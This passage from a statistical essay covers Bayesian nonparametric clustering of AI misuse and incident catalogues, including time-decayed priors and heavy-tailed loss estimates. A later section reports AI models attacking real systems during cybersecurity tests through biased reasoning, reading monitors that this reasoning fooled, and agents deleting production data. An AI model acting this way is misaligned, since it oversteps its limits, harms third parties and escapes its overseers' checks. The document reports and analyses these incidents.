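All of these guarantees assume that a fixed, finite number of groups produced the data. If fraudsters keep inventing schemes, there is no final number to recover, and Ascolani's 2026 results do not cover this case either. Miller and Harrison accept that the posterior for the number of clusters is sensible when a mixture with infinitely many components describes the source well. That answers the objection about the number of clusters, but individual clusters can still be false.

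### How large the error is in practice

Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, asked how much this inconsistency should worry users. They generated 50 data sets of 500 records and 50 of 10,000 from a two-dimensional mixture of four Gaussian components with weights of 44%, 30%, 25% and 1%. They then fitted both a Dirichlet process mixture and a finite mixture with an unknown number of components to each data set.

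The Dirichlet process mixture overestimated the number of components, more visibly at 10,000 records, but usually only by a few tiny clusters. Those clusters contained different records in different posterior samples, so a good summary of the samples removed them. Two summary methods returned exactly four clusters for all 50 of the larger data sets, but another common method did very badly, returning 161 clusters in one example.

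This result is reassuring for ordinary data, including data with a rare component. But the 1% component was compact and far from the other three, and it had about 100 records in the larger data sets. A variant of an existing scam would be less clearly separated from other groups and would have fewer records.

### When a category has the wrong shape

So far we have assumed that the kernel is correct, but there is no reason to expect real categories to be Gaussian. Reports of voice-cloning fraud might form a dense core of similar cases with a long tail of odd ones on one side. A Gaussian mixture can reproduce that shape only by using several overlapping clusters.

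Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, proved that if the kernel is even slightly wrong, the posterior probability of any particular finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate. This happens because the posterior concentrates around the true distribution. No mixture of three Gaussians matches a skewed distribution exactly, so a small enough region around the truth contains no such mixtures, and the posterior eventually puts nearly all its probability inside that region. The same argument applies to any other finite number of Gaussians.

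Cai and colleagues proved this for finite mixtures with an unknown number of components and conjecture that it also holds for Dirichlet process mixtures. Switching to the finite model, the usual advice after Miller and Harrison's result, therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Capping the number of components doesn't avoid it either, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum allowed.

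As records accumulate, the model can split a skewed category into more groups even if the misuse itself hasn't changed. In one dimension, an extra Gaussian adds three parameters (a weight, a centre and a width), and each parameter lowers the log probability by about half of log n, where n is the number of records. Suppose a second Gaussian improves the fit by 0.01 per record. By a rough calculation, that improvement exceeds the penalty at a little over 1,000 records. If a third Gaussian improves the fit by another 0.001 per record, its improvement exceeds the penalty at about 14,000 records.

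Chaumeny and colleagues saw the same thing in measurements of ten genes in 3,005 mouse cells, which biologists had sorted into seven types. When the kernels could model correlations between genes, the most probable number of clusters was eight for both the finite mixture and the Dirichlet process mixture. When they could not, it was 16 and 18 respectively, so the kernel mattered far more than the prior. Good summaries removed most of the difference between the two models but did not undo the splitting.

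Chaumeny and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the wrong kernel mostly split larger clusters into pieces, which an analyst can still interpret. But even with the better kernel, the best agreement with the biologists' types was only 0.38 on the adjusted Rand index, so getting eight clusters for seven types does not mean the clusters closely matched the types.

This causes the most trouble in large categories such as scams. They have enough records for a small misfit to produce a false cluster, and they also absorb real new variants, as the earlier one-dimensional example showed. A small cluster at the edge of a large one is therefore weak evidence of a new category until someone reads its records.

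### Fitting the data less exactly

One reply is to stop requiring the model to fit every detail of the records. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed records are a slightly distorted version of ideal records that follow the model. They condition on the ideal records having an overall distribution similar to that of the observed ones, rather than on the observed records themselves, and call the result a coarsened posterior.

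In a common case there is a simple approximation. Raise the likelihood of the data to the power

ζ = a/(a + n)

where a larger a means less tolerance for distortion. The n records then carry as much evidence as na/(a + n) records would in an ordinary analysis, which never exceeds a. Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a coin. To tolerate an error of about 0.02 in the proportion of heads, they set a = 1,250. If the recorded proportion is 0.51, an ordinary analysis eventually rejects a fair coin, while the coarsened one continues to favour it. At 0.56, both reject it.

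They also fitted a Gaussian mixture to data from two skewed components. The ordinary posterior shifted toward more and more components as the data grew, while the coarsened one settled on two. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) notes that coarsening is easy to add to Gibbs sampling. It works with measurements of individual cells and also replaces the Gaussian kernel with one that can be skewed.

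The main disadvantage Miller and Dunson give is that the coarsened posterior can be more uncertain than necessary, particularly when the model fits better than expected. This loss of certainty is severe for rare misuse. In the earlier example of 50,000 old records and a new scam four standard deviations away, each new report is about 3,000 times as probable under its own cluster as under the old one. With a = 1,250, coarsening raises the likelihood to a power of about 0.024, which reduces that ratio to about 1.2. The 52 reports that were enough to justify a separate cluster would now almost certainly stay in the old one. Coarsening suits a stable map of the main categories, but a better kernel is safer for finding new ones because it reduces the misfit without discounting the evidence.

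### How often records stay together

A sampler produces thousands of groupings, and the cluster numbered 7 in one may be numbered 12 in the next. The share of samples in which two records fall in the same cluster does not depend on this numbering, so it makes sense to compute it for every pair of records.

Suppose five reports are under review. D1 and D2 are missing-dog scams, V1 and V2 are voice-cloning scams, and in D3 the fraudster sent a picture of a missing dog and then phoned in a cloned voice. Out of 1,000 samples,

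- 450 put the three dog reports in one cluster and the two voice reports in another;
- 300 put D3 with the voice reports and keep D1 and D2 together;
- 150 put all five together;
- 100 put D3 with the voice reports and leave D1 and D2 each on their own.

D1 and D2 share a cluster in 450 + 300 + 150 = 900 samples, so the probability that they belong together is 0.90. The same calculation gives the probabilities for the other pairs.

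| | D2 | D3 | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D2 | | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| D3 | | | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| V1 | | | | 1.00 |

D1 and D2 belong together under this model and are probably separate from the voice scams. D3's placement is uncertain, which a single list of clusters would not show.

A standard way to choose one grouping anyway is to minimize Binder's loss, which adds up the gaps between each pair's yes-or-no answer (together or not) and the probability that the pair belongs together. Putting D3 with the dogs scores 0.9 for the pairs it joins and 1.7 for the pairs it separates, a total of 2.6. Putting D3 with the voice scams scores 2.8, so grouping it with the dogs is slightly better. On larger data sets, Chaumeny and colleagues found that Binder's loss, combined with common search methods, could produce far too many clusters. They had much better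 results with variation of information, a distance that is small when each of two groupings can be almost fully worked out from the other.

For 1,600 records, a table of every pair has about 1.28 million entries, which is easy to store. For a million conversations it would have 500 billion, so a team would have to restrict the table to a suspicious cluster and its neighbours.

High pairwise probabilities do not show that a category is real, because they are calculated on the assumption that the kernel and the embedding are right. If the kernel is wrong and there is plenty of data, the model can give a probability near 1 to a split that divides a single category in two. In Chaumeny and colleagues' tests with a wrong kernel, the finite mixture typically gave high probability to one number of components for each data set, but that number differed between data sets from the same source. Refitting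 the model to random halves of the catalogue can expose this false confidence.

### Trying other methods and embeddings

A real category should also appear when a different method is used. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) applied four methods to 3,494 incidents from the OECD's monitor: k-means; latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which treats each text as a blend of topics; non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which breaks a table of word frequencies into additive parts; and BERTopic, which looks for dense groups of texts and leaves the rest unassigned. Agreement between two methods is the percentage of incidents they put in corresponding categories.

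| Methods | Agreement |
|---|---|
| BERTopic and NMF | 96.4% |
| k-means and BERTopic | 91.0% |
| BERTopic and LDA | 86.5% |
| k-means and LDA | 84.9% |
| k-means and NMF | 84.4% |
| LDA and NMF | 81.6% |

These figures overstate how well the methods agree. K-means produced only three clusters, and one of them, a catch-all for general AI and platform risks, held 80.4% of the incidents. If each topic from another method counts as matching the k-means cluster that contains most of its incidents, agreement with k-means cannot fall below 80.4%. NMF's 84.4% is only four percentage points higher. All four methods also used word frequencies from the same texts, so the comparison does not test a different embedding.

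The results for individual categories are more useful. Agreement was 84–89% for autonomous vehicles and 66–68% for facial recognition. In a comparison of NMF and LDA, 85.0% of the incidents in NMF's self-driving topic fell into the matching LDA topic, compared with 71.9% for deepfakes and 67.1% for ChatGPT and generative AI. Distinctive vocabulary probably explains much of this ranking. The most characteristic words of the vehicle cluster include "tesla", "autopilot" and "musk", so part of the agreement may come from words about one company. A new fraud that victims describe in everyday words would score lower on this test even if it were a real category.

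BERTopic left 377 incidents (10.8%) outside its 25 topics, whereas k-means assigns every incident to a cluster. Someone looking for new misuse should read those 377 first.

For a Dirichlet process mixture, it makes sense to run the comparison one cluster at a time. The analyst refits the model with a second embedding and counts how many of the cluster's pairs stay together. A cluster of five records has ten pairs, so if one record leaves, six pairs remain. An overall score would barely change, because it depends mostly on the large clusters.

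### Writing a definition that people can apply

People have to define the proposed category and make the final decision on whether to accept it. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for accepting a new classification scheme, covering relevance, scientific rigour, practical use, neutrality, maintenance, licensing and compatibility with other systems. The policy applies to whole taxonomies, but several of its criteria work well for a single proposed category. Definitions should be clear enough to settle disputes, a scheme should not largely duplicate an existing one, and there should be enough categories to be useful but not so many that they become unwieldy.

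A team can test whether a cluster's definition is clear. One person reads the cluster and writes the definition, with an example of a record that falls just outside it. Two others, who have not seen the cluster, apply the definition to a shuffled set of its members and their nearest neighbours. If the two often disagree, the definition is too vague. If their labels match each other but not the model's assignments, the model probably grouped the records by something other than what the definition describes.

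A category should be new and reasonably broad as well as clear. Any two reviewers would agree about which incidents involve AI-generated media in Kosovo, but the existing categories of political influence and scams already cover them. "Missing-dog scam" is clear and new but too narrow, because a catalogue with a category for every pretext would soon be unwieldy. "Generated images of a fake emergency, used to request money" would cover missing-dog scams and later scams that use other fake emergencies.

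The AI Incident Database's editors also prefer peer-reviewed schemes that someone has already applied across its incidents. That standard is reasonable for a permanent list, but meeting it takes far too long for an alert. A small cluster that passes the reading test could get a provisional name and identifier immediately, so that editors can tag and count further cases while they decide whether to keep the category.

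## Keeping up with misuse that changes

A Dirichlet process mixture treats its records as exchangeable, so swapping a report from March 2025 with one from September 2026 would not change any probability. But the mix of misuse changes over time, and a model that ignores dates adapts slowly to those changes.

### Four reasons the mix changes

The first reason misuse changes is that AI models gain abilities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In an extortion case the company had found a few months earlier, people still directed the attacks. By September 2026, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the more autonomous way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

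Safeguards can also shift misuse to other models. According to Anthropic, staff at the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. When Fable's safeguards got in the way, they switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because they thought those had weaker protections. In a catalogue that covered only Fable, this category of misuse would seem to shrink.

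Offenders also change how their activity looks. The people in Anthropic's weapons cases split their work across many sessions to hide its purpose, and one man in Bangladesh used 29 accounts in turn to produce fake news. The number of sessions or accounts could therefore change even if the misuse stayed the same.

Finally, reporting also changes. According to Atherton's roundups, the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November 2025 to January 2026, then 109 and 148 in the next two quarters. During the second of these periods, Atherton ran concentrated searches of Balkan and other Southeastern European news, so fake medical advertisements from 2024 entered the database in 2026. In a model that uses the order of entry, they would look like a new wave of medical scams. Even the overall trend depends on the denominator. The OECD notes on its incident monitor that AI incidents seem to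 be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### What the model predicts after a run of discoveries

Suppose a catalogue has 1,600 records in 40 categories when a much more capable AI model comes out, and ten of the next 100 records are new kinds of misuse. The Dirichlet process's prior chance of a new category is α/(α + n), where n is the number of records, so the ten discoveries don't raise it. The Pitman–Yor process uses (α + dk)/(α + n) instead, which rises with the number of categories, k. The table uses α = 7.3 for the Dirichlet process, and α = 0 and d = 0.5 for the Pitman–Yor process.

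| Process | Before | After 100 records, none new | After 100 records, ten new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet | 0.45% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Pitman–Yor | 1.25% | 1.18% | 1.47% |

The Dirichlet process gives a lower chance of a new category after the ten discoveries than before them. Refitting α raises it to about 9.5 and the chance to 0.56%, still far below the 10% rate in the latest 100 records, because the 1,600 older records dominate the estimate. The Pitman–Yor process does raise the chance after the discoveries, but it would give the same 1.47% if all 50 categories had appeared years ago.

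These forecasts can still be useful as an alarm. Under the Dirichlet process with α = 7.3, the expected number of new categories in those 100 records is 0.44, and the chance of three or more is about 1%. A team that confirms three new categories should suspect that the source of the records has changed and stop relying on the old forecast. The alarm doesn't show whether offenders, AI models or editors caused the change.

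### From three harm areas to seven

Anthropic's threat reports are a real example of a list that grew. *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) has four case studies: a commercial influence operation, an attempt to collect passwords for security cameras, recruitment fraud, and malware by a novice. *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) adds ten, including data extortion, ransomware for sale, North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs by fraud, and a romance scam bot. The November report covers a single espionage campaign. These 15 cases fit under three headings (cyber operations, influence operations, and scams and fraud), while the September 2026 report has seven headings.

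| Harm area in September 2026 | In the 2025 reports | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | All three | Much more autonomous |
| Influence operations | March | More cases, several linked to states |
| Scams and fraud | March and August | Same heading |
| Surveillance | Traces in March, under other headings | New heading, larger projects |
| Conventional weapons | Absent | Probably some new conduct |
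| Biological misuse | Absent | More capable models and first disclosure |
| Illicit distillation | Absent | New heading, conduct already known |

Developing conventional weapons is the strongest candidate for new conduct. Anthropic describes people who use Claude to develop weapons software as a new category of offender that it has identified since November 2025. One group, which worked on military drones, began operating in May 2026, so no 2025 report could have included it. Weapons programmes are old, and governments and United Nations panels have long investigated them using recovered hardware and public sources. Using Claude for the engineering is new, though some of that use may have begun before Anthropic reported it.

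Biological misuse is harder to classify because model capability and public reporting changed at the same time. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance. To its knowledge, no company had previously published evidence of such potential misuse on its own platform, so the lack of earlier published cases is weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic also does not assert that the scientists in its five cases intended harm, so the category may include legitimate work.

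Surveillance is mostly a new heading for existing kinds of misuse. The novice malware author in the March 2025 report had a toolkit with facial recognition, but Anthropic presented the case as an example of malware. In nearly all the surveillance cases of 2026, governments targeted diaspora and dissident communities they had pursued before. One commercial platform closely matches a product that journalists described in 2023. But surveillance now requires less labour. A single consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system covering about 25 million SIM cards.

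Illicit distillation means secretly collecting a model's outputs on a large scale to train another model. Anthropic first disclosed such campaigns in February 2026, although it notes that OpenAI had been drawing attention to the practice since early 2025. Atherton filed the February disclosure under cybersecurity and malicious automation, but Anthropic's September report gives distillation its own section. Conduct that Atherton counted as another case of an existing category is therefore a new category in Anthropic's report.

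By a rough calculation, a Dirichlet process would have predicted this growth poorly. Three categories among 15 cases suggest an α of about 0.8. At that value, the expected number of new categories in the next 40 cases is one, and the chance of four or more is about 2%. The September report has several dozen cases and four new areas. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so this is not a fair test of how misuse itself changes. It does show that a model fitted to one year's reports can predict the next year's list poorly.

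Counting headings also misses changes within them. "Cyber operations" would cover cases from every report, but the shift from using AI to write malware to using it to run most of an intrusion may matter more for defence than the addition of a surveillance heading.

### Agents in the incident database

The AI Incident Database shows a similar change in cases where nobody intended harm. In his roundup for February to April 2026, Atherton noted a "pronounced cluster" of incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that can act in other software as well as answer questions. He classed seven of the 109 new incidents as failures of ordinary work. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database while working on a separate task. In another, an agent tidying a computer desktop deleted a folder with 15 years of family photographs.

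Even if the ordinary Dirichlet process had put all seven of these incidents in their own cluster, the probability it gives to more of them would rise slowly. With no earlier incidents in that cluster, the prior probability that the next record joins it is 7 in about 1,477, or 0.5%. The seven made up 6.4% of the latest quarter's records, about 13 times as high a share. The model therefore gives too little weight to recent clusters as well as to future ones.

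Atherton's headings changed as well. The February–April roundup had a separate group of five cybersecurity and misuse cases, with a note that some also involved agents. In the next roundup, Atherton put 11 of 148 incidents under a single heading for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse. The combined share fell from 11% to 7%, but this is weak evidence of a decline because several notable agent incidents from late July came after the cut-off and were left for the following roundup. Someone comparing only the headings might even conclude that agents' workflow failures had disappeared.

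### When a test reaches a real system

The break-ins during AI tests in 2026 are a harder case. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the company's testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) notes that the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. A text embedding would therefore probably place these reports near reports of ordinary hacking.

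Anthropic first said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly described the internet as part of the simulation. In September, after a longer investigation and the discovery of a fourth incident, Anthropic instead attributed the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task.

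Much of the support for this revision came from experiments in which researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in its original run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. A news report, or even the original transcript alone, could not have shown this.

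The incidents also differ from one another. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model first concluded that it had reached a copy of the entire internet, then stopped when it realised it had not. A cluster based on the misconfigured test would include both incidents but exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers in that incident had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access.

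Anthropic considers the four incidents more severe than earlier misbehaviour but not a new kind of misalignment. One of its earlier examples of biased reasoning is a model that justified fixing prices in a simulated business. Grouping by cause would therefore put a report of hacking with a report of price-fixing, even though the two texts have almost nothing in common, while grouping by method would put the hacking report with reports of crimes that people planned. It would be very hard to produce both groupings with a mixture fitted to one embedding.

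Including the AI's own account in the record can also cause incidents to be misfiled. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning to detect sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A language model that summarises transcripts for a catalogue could make the same mistake and file a real break-in as a harmless exercise.

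### Letting old records fade

The simplest way to bring dates into the model is to give older records less weight. Blei and Frazier's *Distance Dependent Chinese Restaurant Processes* (2009) does this by linking records to one another instead of assigning them directly to clusters. Each record links to another with a probability that depends on the distance between them, or to itself with a probability proportional to α. Records connected by links form a cluster. When the distance is a gap in time, each record can link only to itself or to earlier records.

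A decay function, f, converts the age of a record into a weight. *Advances in Bayesian random partition models* (2023), a review, says that the function should never be negative or infinite, should never increase with distance and should approach zero at infinite distance. A 90-day half-life meets these conditions:

f(age) = 2^(−age/90)

Before the text is considered, the next record then

- joins cluster k with probability (sum of f over the records in k)/(α + sum of f over all records);
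- opens a new cluster with probability α/(α + sum of f over all records).

Suppose α = 1 and a small catalogue has three clusters. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the records in a cluster have the same age.

| Cluster | Records | Age in days | Weight of each | Total weight | Ordinary chance | Time-decayed chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity investment scams | 40 | 360 | 0.063 | 2.50 | 71% | 21% |
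| Invented court citations | 12 | 90 | 0.500 | 6.00 | 21% | 51% |
| Agents that delete data | 3 | 30 | 0.794 | 2.38 | 5% | 20% |
| New cluster | – | – | – | 1.00 | 2% | 8% |

Three recent agent incidents now count almost as much as 40 scams from a year ago. The kernel then uses the text to adjust these chances, as before. If records keep arriving in the AI Incident Database at that quarter's pace, the same half-life would raise the next record's chance of joining the seven agent failures from 0.5% to about 3%.

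The decay also changes the effect of α. If 148 incidents arrive every quarter, the total weight of all past records levels off at about 210 instead of growing. With α = 7.3, about 3.4% of records would then keep opening new clusters indefinitely, at about five a quarter. A team that expects one new cluster a quarter would need an α of about 1.4. Adding a decay function without lowering α would keep producing false discoveries.

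The chance of a new cluster also rises when no records arrive. If the small catalogue receives none for another 90 days, every weight halves and the chance of a new cluster goes from 8% to 16%. That may be reasonable after a real lull in misuse, but it makes no sense if records stopped only because the editor was away.

The most serious drawback is that rare events lose almost all their weight. A single severe incident from two years ago has a weight of only 0.0036. With α = 1.4, the prior odds are nearly 400 to 1 that a second such incident will open a new cluster rather than join the first. Under the ordinary rule with α = 7.3, they are about 7 to 1. If the texts are not similar enough to overcome those odds, the catalogue will list a known danger as new and separate it from what people learned the first time. A slower decay, such as 1/(1 + age/90), leaves the old incident a weight of 0.11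 and reduces the odds to about 13 to 1. It would be safer to let people confirm severe categories and keep them available permanently.

The date of an event is also better than its date of entry for studying how misuse changes, because the date of entry mostly shows when investigators and editors did their work. The fourth of Anthropic's break-ins happened in January 2026, but the company found it in August. Of the 12 consecutive Kosovo entries in the AI Incident Database, six have event dates between 5 and 15 May 2026, shortly before an election. These dates suggest a real burst within a batch that came from an editor's research. Some entries have no event date.

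### Working in periods

Amr Ahmed and Eric Xing's 2008 recurrent Chinese restaurant process divides time into periods such as months. In its simplest form, the weight of a cluster is the number of its records in the previous month plus the number so far in the current one. A cluster with 12 records last month and three this month has a weight of 15. One with 200 older records but none in either month has a weight of zero, so it has died out, and the next record of the same kind has to open a new cluster.

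This rule is easy to explain and suits monthly reviews, because the order of records within a month does not matter. But the cutoff is abrupt, so a report on 31 May counts fully throughout June and not at all on 1 July. Longer periods make forgetting less abrupt but slow the response to change. Versions that also count earlier periods, with gradually decreasing weights, behave much more like the half-life rule, and Blei and Frazier show that their process can reproduce Ahmed and Xing's.

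### Clusters that move

Fading changes only the clusters' weights. A dependent Dirichlet process, which Steven MacEachern introduced around 2000, also lets the clusters' content change. It has a separate distribution, G_t, for each time t, and makes the distributions for nearby times similar. According to *Dependent Dirichlet processes via thinning* (2025), it is still arguably the most popular model of this type.

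*The Dependent Dirichlet Process and Related Models* (2020) describes several ways to build a dependent Dirichlet process. The clusters can keep their weights while their centres move with time or with earlier observations, or they can keep their centres while the weights change. In another version, by Ascolani, Lijoi and Ruggiero, the clusters present at the start are removed at random, so later distributions contain fewer and fewer of them.

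Moving centres suit a category such as impersonation fraud, which might shift gradually from fake advertisements to cloned voices and then to live video. A fixed Gaussian cluster would have to cover all three or split. But a moving cluster can follow the misuse so closely that the model never flags anything new. In the earlier distance example, a record had to lie about 4.15 standard deviations from a cluster of 500 before a new cluster became the better choice. A centre that shifts by half a standard deviation a month moves that far within nine months without triggering an alert. It therefore makes sense to compare each cluster's centre with its position a year earlier and have someone read the records if it has moved far.

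Many of these models also assume that the overall pattern stays the same over time. *Generalized Polya Urn for Time-varying Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2012) lets clusters appear, disappear and move, but the distribution at every time follows the same Dirichlet process mixture prior. The prior for the month after a major AI release is therefore the same as for any other month. This suits steady turnover in misuse better than a sudden jump in AI ability.

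Computation is another drawback. *Conjugacy properties of time-evolving Dirichlet and gamma random measures* (2016) notes that exact results about the posterior are hard to derive for models built from stick-breaking. An analyst has to rely more on simulation, with more settings to choose and less chance of noticing when the sampler has failed. For a catalogue of 1,600 incidents, I expect the half-life rule to be a better starting point.

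### Bursts and copycats

The Dirichlet–Hawkes process, which Nan Du and colleagues published in 2015, is built for records that come in bursts. It replaces the size of each cluster with an intensity, λₖ(t), that jumps when a record joins and then fades. As *Interactions in Information Spread* (2022) explains, a constant background rate, λ₀, takes the place of α. A record that arrives at time t then

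- joins cluster k with prior probability λₖ(t)/(λ₀ + sum of all intensities);
- opens a new cluster with prior probability λ₀/(λ₀ + sum of all intensities).

This resembles the half-life rule, but the process also models when records arrive and can learn how quickly each cluster's influence fades. The influence of a scam that spreads for a week can therefore fade much faster than that of a legal problem that takes months to reach the news. Learning these patterns requires reliable dates and enough records in each cluster, and a new kind of misuse has too few records.

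New clusters appear at a constant background rate, λ₀. If λ₀ is 0.02 a day, the expected number of new clusters is about seven a year, whether the catalogue receives 100 records or 10,000. More publicity for old kinds of misuse therefore does not increase the expected number of new ones, which is an advantage over counting records. But a capability jump does not raise λ₀ either, unless the analyst lets λ₀ vary.

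A burst of reporting can also look like a burst of misuse. If the model used entry dates, the Kosovo batch would create a very active cluster that attracts later reports. *Powered Hawkes-Dirichlet Process* (2021) allows some control over this by raising the intensities to a chosen power. If one cluster's intensity is nine times another's, a power of 0.5 reduces the ratio to three, and a power of zero makes the two equal. A French paper on the same method, *Le Processus Powered Dirichlet-Hawkes comme A Priori Flexible pour Clustering Temporel* (2022), describes this as choosing how much publication dates should count relative to the text. The analyst still has to choose the power, and one that suits a criminal campaign may not suit an editor's research project.

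### Restarting after a model release

A team may prefer to keep the ordinary mixture model and adjust it when a major AI model comes out, most obviously by raising α. With 1,600 records, increasing α from 7.3 to 73 raises the prior chance of a new cluster from 0.45% to 4.4%. But a higher α also makes it harder for a new cluster to grow. When the second report of a new scheme arrives, the prior odds are 73 to 1 in favour of opening another cluster over joining the first report.

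Reducing the weight of every old record to a tenth works better. The chance of a new cluster is again 4.4%, because 7.3/(7.3 + 160) equals 73/(73 + 1,600). But new records keep their full weight, so the odds against the second report joining the first are only 7.3 to 1. This is the half-life rule with one sudden drop instead of a gradual decline, and it has the same problem with rare old categories.

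Misuse can also change without a new AI model, so release dates are an imperfect guide to when it changes. The attackers in Anthropic's November 2025 report built their own framework around an existing coding tool, and Anthropic says that publicly available frameworks now offer much of the same structure. The alarm based on three new categories in 100 records could trigger a restart in such cases, but only after people have recognised the new categories.

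None of these repairs automatically raises the predicted rate of new kinds after several discoveries. A team can use recent records to estimate that rate separately. If three of the last 100 randomly sampled records were new kinds, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. That interval is wide, but it is less misleading than a forecast that falls after every discovery.

### Changes that the records do not show

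Time-dependent models can respond only to differences that appear in the records. In Anthropic's November 2025 case, the attackers divided their operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on their own, and mostly used standard open-source tools. The way they combined the tasks was new, as was how little human direction the system needed. If each record were one task, every model described here could group these records with ordinary security work. A decay function might make this worse, because recent security work would have the most weight.

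This problem is probably common. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk offenders from low-risk ones. In its September 2026 report, the company says that requests to buy goods for weapons programmes look ordinary individually. It also describes a Chinese surveillance operation that showed no novel capabilities and stood out only because of its place in the state bureaucracy.

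Extra fields in each record can help, such as the number of linked sessions, the share of steps that a person approved, whether a target was real, and who would use the result. These fields would need their own kernel or a separate mixture, because one number has little influence beside an embedding with hundreds of dimensions. But people usually learn which field matters only after an investigation shows what was new.

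Adding a new field can also make familiar kinds of misuse look new. If a team starts recording human approval in 2026, earlier records will be blank in that field, and the model may separate old records from new ones only because of the blanks. Before using the field for alerts, the team should fill it in for a random sample of older records and mark the remaining blanks as unknown rather than zero.

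## Estimating rare and severe events within a category

A separate severity model has to estimate how bad the next case of a familiar kind could be, usually from very few records of severe cases.

### Two models that agree about ordinary losses

Suppose the losses in one category of fraud follow a Gaussian distribution when measured in log10 dollars (5 means $100,000 and 6 means $1 million), with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.7. About 95% of losses then fall between $4,200 and $2.4 million. A second model is identical up to $1 million but follows a power law above it, with a tail index of τ = 1.2:

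P(loss > x) = P(loss > $1 million) × (x/$1 million)^(−τ)

| Loss above | Gaussian in log dollars | Power law | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1 |
| $10 million | 0.21% | 0.48% | 2.3 |
| $100 million | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 33 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 182 million | 1 in 52,000 | 3,500 |

If the category produces 200 losses a year, the average wait for a loss above $1 billion is about 260 years under the power law and 900,000 years under the Gaussian. California's law on frontier AI models, SB 53, also sets one of its thresholds at $1 billion in property damage, as Gomez, Harré and colleagues note in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026).

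A year of ordinary cases does little to distinguish the two models. Both predict about 15 losses above $1 million. The geometric mean of those losses would be about $2.1 million under the Gaussian and $2.3 million under the power law, but with only 15 losses, chance alone shifts it by about 20%. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions a $25.6 million scam that used general-purpose AI. A loss at least that large has a chance of about 1 in 3,400 under the Gaussian and 1 in 640 under the power law, so even this case does not settle which model is right.

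The choice of distribution also affects the average loss, which a team might use to rank categories. Under the power law, the average is about $616,000, and losses above $1 billion account for nearly a fifth of it. Under the Gaussian, the average is $367,000, and losses above $1 billion account for about $7 of it.

### Why small clusters look cautious

A small cluster in a Dirichlet process mixture seems to avoid this problem, because its predictive distribution for the next record is a heavy-tailed Student-t. Suppose a cluster's n losses, measured in log10 dollars, have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, and the prior for the cluster's centre and width is very vague. The predictive distribution then has n − 1 degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.7 × √(1 + 1/n).

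| Losses in the cluster | Chance that the next exceeds $1 billion |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 310 |
| 20 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 15 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 135 million |
| Centre and width known exactly | 1 in 182 million |

With five losses, the model gives a billion-dollar loss a far higher chance than the power law did, even though none of the five was extreme. The tail is thick because the cluster's width is still uncertain. There is a 7% chance that the true standard deviation exceeds 1.5, and a cluster that wide would produce billion-dollar losses fairly often.

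As ordinary losses accumulate, that uncertainty shrinks and the tail thins. Ninety-five more ordinary cases reduce the estimated chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 in 310 to 1 in 15 million, even if none of them comes near that size. These cases are good evidence about the middle of the distribution, but the conclusion about $1 billion depends on assuming that the same Gaussian still holds at 10,000 times the median loss. The estimates are therefore most falsely reassuring for the largest categories, which have the most data.

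When converted back to dollars, the Student-t prediction also implies an infinite average loss for a cluster of any size, so a team should not use it to calculate average losses.

### What a Dirichlet process does to a heavy tail

A base distribution with a heavy tail lets the model create clusters with very large or very variable losses. This remedy works less well than it seems, because draws from a Dirichlet process have far thinner tails than their base distribution. Hani Doss and Thomas Sellke proved this in 1982 for any base distribution that gives no single value a positive probability.

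Palacios Ramírez, de Carvalho and Gutiérrez (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed NGG-Mixture Models*, restate the result as a pair of bounds. Write t for α times the probability that the base distribution gives to values above y. For any r > 1 and all large enough y, the probability that a draw G gives to values above y satisfies

exp(−r log|log t| / t) ≤ 1 − G(y) ≤ exp(−1 / (t |log t|^r))

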